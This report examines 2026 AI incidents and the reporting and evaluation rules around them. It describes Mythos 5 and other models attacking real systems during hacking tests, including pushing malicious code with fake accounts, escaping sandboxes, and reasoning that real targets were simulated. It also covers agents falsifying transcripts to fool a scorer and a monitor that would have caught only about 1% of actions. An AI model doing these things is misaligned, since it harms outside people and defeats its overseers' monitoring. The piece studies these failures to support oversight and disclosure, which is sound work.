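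Whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm in these exercises, it had written, correctly, that the systems, or at least the people, were simulated. A model that attacks only what it believes is simulated may be doing what it is supposed to do in a hacking test, but Mythos 5 had also concluded that it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. Anthropic thinks its models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations.

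Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause in the training, but it found a decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. Staff found the version without this practice much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a partly trained copy of the model more of this practice. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, that copy had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the finished Mythos 5. The scores overlapped a good deal, and there were only 60 runs of each, but this is the most direct evidence that training affected the bias.

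### A test with the internet switched on deliberately

While Anthropic was reviewing its transcripts, Mythos 5 was acting against real people in another test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running hacking exercises in which it had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs. UK AISI counted 10 such runs out of 122 across all the models it tested, so the other models did this in 1 of their 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the attempt failed.

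Nobody had connected these machines by mistake, so a misconfigured connection can't explain the attack. The difference between 21% and about 1% also suggests that the model was responsible, although some of the other models may have been less capable of attempting such an attack. AISI still accepted part of the blame, saying that its own "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had enabled the incident to some degree, The Record reported. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and described tighter internet controls and live monitoring in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

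AISI's first technical paper, quoted by Willison, said it was uncertain how far the model had recognised that its targets were real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulation of the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four added, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every rerun. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

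AISI's result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped the upload. The difference may be due to where the text appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output the model received, while AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work. The effect of Anthropic's own reminders had faded within three turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for a coding assistant, but people who use such assistants keep these files too. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than any other model in the comparison, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would have supported both conclusions, though researchers more easily overlook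 a weak argument for the true answer.

Across 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic's own figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were much higher, at 31% and 33%, partly because it counted more kinds of harm.

But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better dispositions and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to its training, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between the two organisations. Anthropic's experiment with extra training supports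 its view, but it can't show how much of the improvement would remain if the models didn't suspect a test.

### Several causes for one intrusion

Aviation investigators look for a chain of causes, from an airline's organisation to the pilot's last error. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), from Harvard University and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applies this approach to AI agents and identifies three types of cause. System factors come from an agent's training and design. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

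| Type of cause | In the Claude incidents | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| System | Mythos 5 had little practice in accepting failure; Opus 4.6 had a command for giving up that didn't work | Different training; a tested exit |
| Contextual | An open connection that the prompt denied; no stated limits; a real company with a fictional one's name; targets that went offline | A sealed network; clear limits; a check that the exercise is solvable |
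| Cognitive: understanding | Mythos 5 and the research model took real systems for simulated ones | Training that reduces biased reasoning |
| Cognitive: decision-making | Opus 4.7 attacked without checking that it had permission | Training to stop and ask |

Ezell and colleagues accept that the types overlap. The prompt, for example, was part of the system but also defined the task. Their framework is more useful here for finding remedies than for assigning blame.

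One way to identify a cause is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. If the network had been sealed, none of the four models would have reached a real organisation by the routes they used. If each model had stopped at the first good sign that a target was real and outside the exercise, the open connection would have led to no damage. Either change could have prevented the harm, so misconfiguration and misalignment can both be causes. In July, Anthropic was right that the test had failed, but it should not have treated this as a reason to discount the models' behaviour.

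The two causes also multiply each other's effects. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 tests have an open connection by mistake, and a model attacks a real system in 80% of those, causing 80 intrusions. A model that attacks in 30% would cause 30, and halving the number of open connections would then cut that to 15. For tests, reliably sealing the environment is the surest remedy, because it works however the model behaves. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI likewise treats secure test environments as essential whether or not a model behaves as expected, and examines alignment as a separate contributor.

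Anthropic's new rules for outside testers address most of the contextual causes. They require a sealed network by default, a check that the exercise has a solution, and limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may be false ("You do not have internet access").

Outside a test, the model's disposition matters more, because a customer's agent usually needs working connections to do its job. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and extra safeguards are in place. Its own results give some reason for doubt. In simulated programming tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs. Mythos 5.1 never did, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%, so the problem wasn't confined to Mythos 5.

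Public records have mostly kept the simpler explanation, misconfiguration. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, covers the first three incidents and, in AI-generated text, attributes them to a malfunction "due to misconfiguration of test environments". The entry also mentions a temporary halt in AI training. Anthropic had described that halt on 31 August in a post that also named two alignment problems, so information about those problems was probably available when the monitor recorded misconfiguration as the only cause.

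News coverage could leave a similar impression. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September report, said that "The cause was not a model deciding to break out." That is correct, because the internet connection was open, but Anthropic's new assessment was mainly about what the models did after reaching the internet.

### Did the models know?

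The September verdict is well supported under the broad definition of misalignment, most clearly for Mythos 5, but much less secure under the strict definition, which requires the model to have known what it was doing.

Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but mostly thought it had permission, and it held back when it learned otherwise. By the strict definition, it made a careless mistake. The same is probably true of Opus 4.6, which thought the machines it attacked were part of the exercise. The research model was badly wrong about where it was, but it stopped every time Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. None of the three clearly knew it was doing something its developer would forbid.

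Mythos 5 is harder to judge. In AISI's reruns, it attacked even in cases where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm a real person. This suggests it knew about the harm, but its answer depended on who was listening, so it may not have had one settled belief. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and a plain statement that the host was real did stop the original upload.

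The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 knew comes from the three AISI reruns in which it attacked despite a written instruction not to. But in those reruns it was also given a contradictory summary and may have suspected a simulation, so the strict verdict is plausible for Mythos 5 but unproven.

The lack of proof that the model knew it was causing harm is only mildly reassuring for a developer. A model that reasons its way out of noticing harm can do as much damage as one that causes it knowingly, and may be harder to catch. Anthropic estimated that one of its existing monitors would have flagged only about 1% of the actions Mythos 5 took.

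METR agreed in September to investigate all four incidents over an initial term of eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. AISI is also giving it the UK transcripts. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October it published a separate, much lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check its reading of that incident, but they still depend mainly on the company's own account of the other three.

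## What developers must report and what they choose to publish

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves how much to tell the public about their models' intrusions in 2026. KQED reported that California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, even though hundreds of agents took part. California and the European Union have reporting rules, but these cover only some events, and the reports go to officials. Outsiders learn most of the rest from documents that developers publish voluntarily or allow evaluators to publish.

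### Three sets of rules

California's law, SB 53, applies only to companies that train very large models, using more than 10^26 calculations. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the text the governor signed in September 2025.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. A separate article requires the same of the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers who sign it should report these incidents.

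| | SB 53 | Article 73 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; a catastrophe; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights |
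| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | The market surveillance authority of the country where it happened | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours (to a suitable authority, such as the police) if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
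| Does the public learn of it? | Only through anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 | Not routinely | Not routinely |

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below both thresholds. It injured nobody, so the clause on loss of control didn't apply either.

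The clause on deception comes closest. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking skill rather than to provoke deception. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and it is debatable whether a few crude falsifications raised the risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to decide such questions, and outsiders may never learn that they came up.

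Members of the public can also report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to review the public's. A large developer, which the law defines as one with yearly revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. The maximum fine for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of the developer's yearly revenue.

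Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Some secrecy is justified because a report may describe a weakness that nobody has repaired. But the exemption has no end date, so it still applies after the repair, when that reason is gone. A yearly summary without names won't help a customer decide whether to trust a particular model.

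SB 53 does require one kind of report that could have covered the Hugging Face agents, most of which ran on an internal prototype. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential too.

### Testing the rules on ten incidents

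In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether rules like these would catch the events they are meant to catch. They built their own framework of eight criteria and applied it to ten documented incidents. The framework labels each incident "escalate" (it needs international coordination), "alert" (authorities should share information or offer support) or "discard".

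The framework classified five incidents as "escalate", including the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code. It classified two as "alert" and three as "discard". One discarded case was an allegation that OpenAI failed to warn the authorities about a user whose violent conversations its systems had flagged, and who later carried out a school shooting. The framework discarded it at the first step because the AI had not caused the harm and had only provided a chance to detect it. That follows the framework's logic, but a regulator would surely want to know about such a case.

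The team tested its own framework but did not test the laws. It criticizes SB 53 and the AI Act by comparing their wording with the problems found in the ten cases. It describes four features of such rules that cause authorities to miss incidents.

The first is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may notice immediately that thieves have copied its model's weights, but never find out what they do with the copy. SB 53's clause on stolen weights requires developers to report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. Gomez and colleagues write that property damage also counts, but the wording they cite comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers, and the definition that governs developers' reports leaves it out. If a foreign government stole a model and used it to empty bank accounts, the clause would not require a report, however obvious the theft was.

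Public health rules, by contrast, require countries to notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox, without waiting for an epidemic. The team's framework similarly calls for immediate escalation of three kinds of event: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted as the third kind on the day it began. The EU code partly follows this approach, because a serious cybersecurity breach starts its five-day deadline even if nobody is hurt.

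Earlier triggers also produce more false alarms, but the study can't show how many because all ten of its incidents were already well known. To measure this, someone would have to run the framework on a few hundred ordinary, mostly harmless events from a developer's records.

The second problem is judging each event separately. In one of the ten incidents, thousands of people used the image generator in Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, including minors. At the peak they made about 6,700 an hour. The framework handles the case as follows:

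1. AI caused the harm, and no exclusion applies.
2. None of the three immediate triggers applies.
3. The images share a root cause, so the assessor treats them as one cluster.
4. A single image rates 2 or 3 on a five-point scale of severity, and escalation normally requires a 4. The team judged that millions of images together reach 4 or 5.
5. The harm crosses borders, so the result is "escalate".

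The fourth step is weak. Elsewhere, the team reports that the case scored no higher than level 3 in any category of harm when measured against the scale's detailed descriptions. It reached level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for combining scores. The verdict therefore depended on the assessors' view that the harm was obviously severe. Most people would share that view, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could follow the written scale and rate the case at level 3.

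Under SB 53 the same images would almost certainly not count, because they killed nobody and did not come from a "single incident". European financial regulation has a better rule, which requires banks to combine computer failures with the same root cause before deciding whether to report them.

Thresholds can also be hard to apply. The AI Act's thresholds include a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, but an engineer can't tell from a log whether one has occurred. SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are clear, but they leave out a great deal of serious harm. The financial rules instead use several moderate thresholds that a company can check within a day, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

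The fourth problem is harm with no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single event happened on a particular date, so a rule about incidents has no date from which to count a reporting deadline. If the rule treated the whole situation as an incident, the duty to report would never end.

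Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in developers' figures, as banks do with fraud losses. If the share of users affected rose from 0.07% to 0.10% while the number of users stayed the same, about 200,000 more people would be affected, which could trigger a report. The proposal would require every developer to measure the same thing in the same way, which they don't do now. A developer whose figures were bad but steady could also avoid ever having to report anything.

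The paper's best argument for compulsory reporting is that, for most kinds of AI incident, developers notice the danger long before anyone else and have the least reason to disclose it. Until the laws cover more of the early signs of danger, outsiders depend on whatever companies agree to share.

### Reports that companies agreed to

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a one-month pilot assessment of the four companies. METR stated that none of them had removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

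METR charted the 44 agent incidents mentioned earlier on two scales, which it explains in a June progress report (METR, 2026). "Overreach" measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and "deceptiveness" measures what it did to hide this. An agent that openly breaks out of its sandbox scores high on the first scale and low on the second, while one that stays within its limits but lies about having run a test has the opposite scores. Two scales are more informative than a single severity score because the two kinds of behaviour call for different remedies. But judging whether an agent acted "knowingly" again requires establishing what the model knew, which is difficult. The count of 44 also has no denominator, so it can't show whether such behaviour is becoming more common.

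Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, and METR has reviewed parts of several. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

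Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have reached the right conclusion for poor reasons. METR could catch the miscounted answer because Anthropic had shown it unpublished material. METR then posted both its original review and a version updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and told readers to prefer the original. This was sensible because otherwise a company could correct its mistakes without the public learning of them.

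### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI went further and invited outside evaluators to work inside the companies for longer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo isn't neutral, because it hopes to do this kind of work itself, but the facts support its example, since even a perfect test of every released model would have missed the prototype that most of the agents ran on.

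Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team of six from METR. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The update also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish, and said Anthropic was talking to Hugging Face.

These terms are an improvement. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report under an older agreement, the company could have blocked the whole review. It didn't, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. But readers can learn little from this about how a company uses a veto, because they would never see a review it had blocked.

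OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Its agreements with them also cover disputes and conflicts of interest.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. They will look at training, testing and use inside the company, and examine whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

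NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the arrangement looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) reached the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but noted that its announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September.

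The difference matters most for problems that nobody has thought of. An assessor hired to review alignment tests can find that the tests are weak. Someone who can read what an ordinary employee reads might also have found the messages that OpenAI's agents were leaving for one another in May. But a narrow task with a deadline may produce a clearer answer than asking six people to look for problems across a company with thousands of staff.

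Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Without this right, readers couldn't tell whether Apollo had looked and found nothing or hadn't been allowed to look.

### A report with most of its evidence removed

On 5 November, METR published the first big test of these arrangements, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI was speeding up AI development, which affects how long governments and other outsiders have to prepare for more powerful models.

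*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked on its assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal figures on training, and it interviewed staff, but it didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

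Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and say when a conclusion depended on missing information. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to take on trust |
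|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast as before | A combined index of test results, rising 1.9 times as fast | Unpublished evidence that also shaped the estimate |
| AI accounts for roughly 80% of the increase | METR's reasoning and its warning that the figure is subjective | Some of the evidence against other explanations |
| Nothing METR saw would clearly stop progress from speeding up further | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

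Even the first row is uncertain. The index has a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give a range from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who had only the index could fairly believe that progress had hardly changed or had nearly tripled. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence it couldn't publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this to mean that the real case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but the redactions prevent readers from checking it, and METR wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations.

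METR's access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and internal statements. In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report said AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator was 1.97.

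The public sentence presented a close call as a clear "no". It wasn't false, but nobody reading the public report could have known how close the call was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

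### Reasons for secrecy and for openness

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

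If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, a document that helps everyone speed up would make it worse. But the same details are worth a lot of money to Anthropic, so it would have wanted to hide them even if they posed no danger. An outsider can't tell which motive was behind a particular deletion. It would help if the company sorted its redactions by reason. SB 53 partly requires this for the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer has to describe and justify what it removes from them, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. That rule doesn't cover an evaluator's report.

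Six weeks before METR's report came out, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Accountants can audit a firm because they have agreed standards, but nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might escape human control, and the companies' claims about it are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore argued that evaluators should work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

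Cotra expects this to have three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they can't easily discuss in private for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they would probably weigh safety against speed differently because they gain less from speed. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

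The last benefit is most relevant to embedded evaluators, who depend on the company for access. Cotra considers the METR report on the Hugging Face attack, which she co-wrote, a fairly good example. It explained its methods but left out the prompts and code used for the analysis. She tells readers who have studied it carefully that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". Few people could interpret the November report that well.

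Her first benefit conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redaction, since both depend on other companies learning from what Anthropic publishes. The conflict is mild when the evidence concerns safety. If a rival learns how Anthropic monitors its agents, the rival's agents become safer and Anthropic loses little. But publishing evidence about how to do research faster could spread the acceleration that METR was measuring. Anthropic's case for redaction was therefore about as strong in November as it is ever likely to be, and it would be much weaker for a report on another intrusion.

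People other than METR could still see some of the hidden evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report. A second evaluator under the same secrecy rules could also read the evidence and say publicly whether it agrees with METR, without revealing anything to a competitor. METR's researchers disagreed about the pace of progress even after seeing the evidence, so a second evaluator might well reach a different conclusion.
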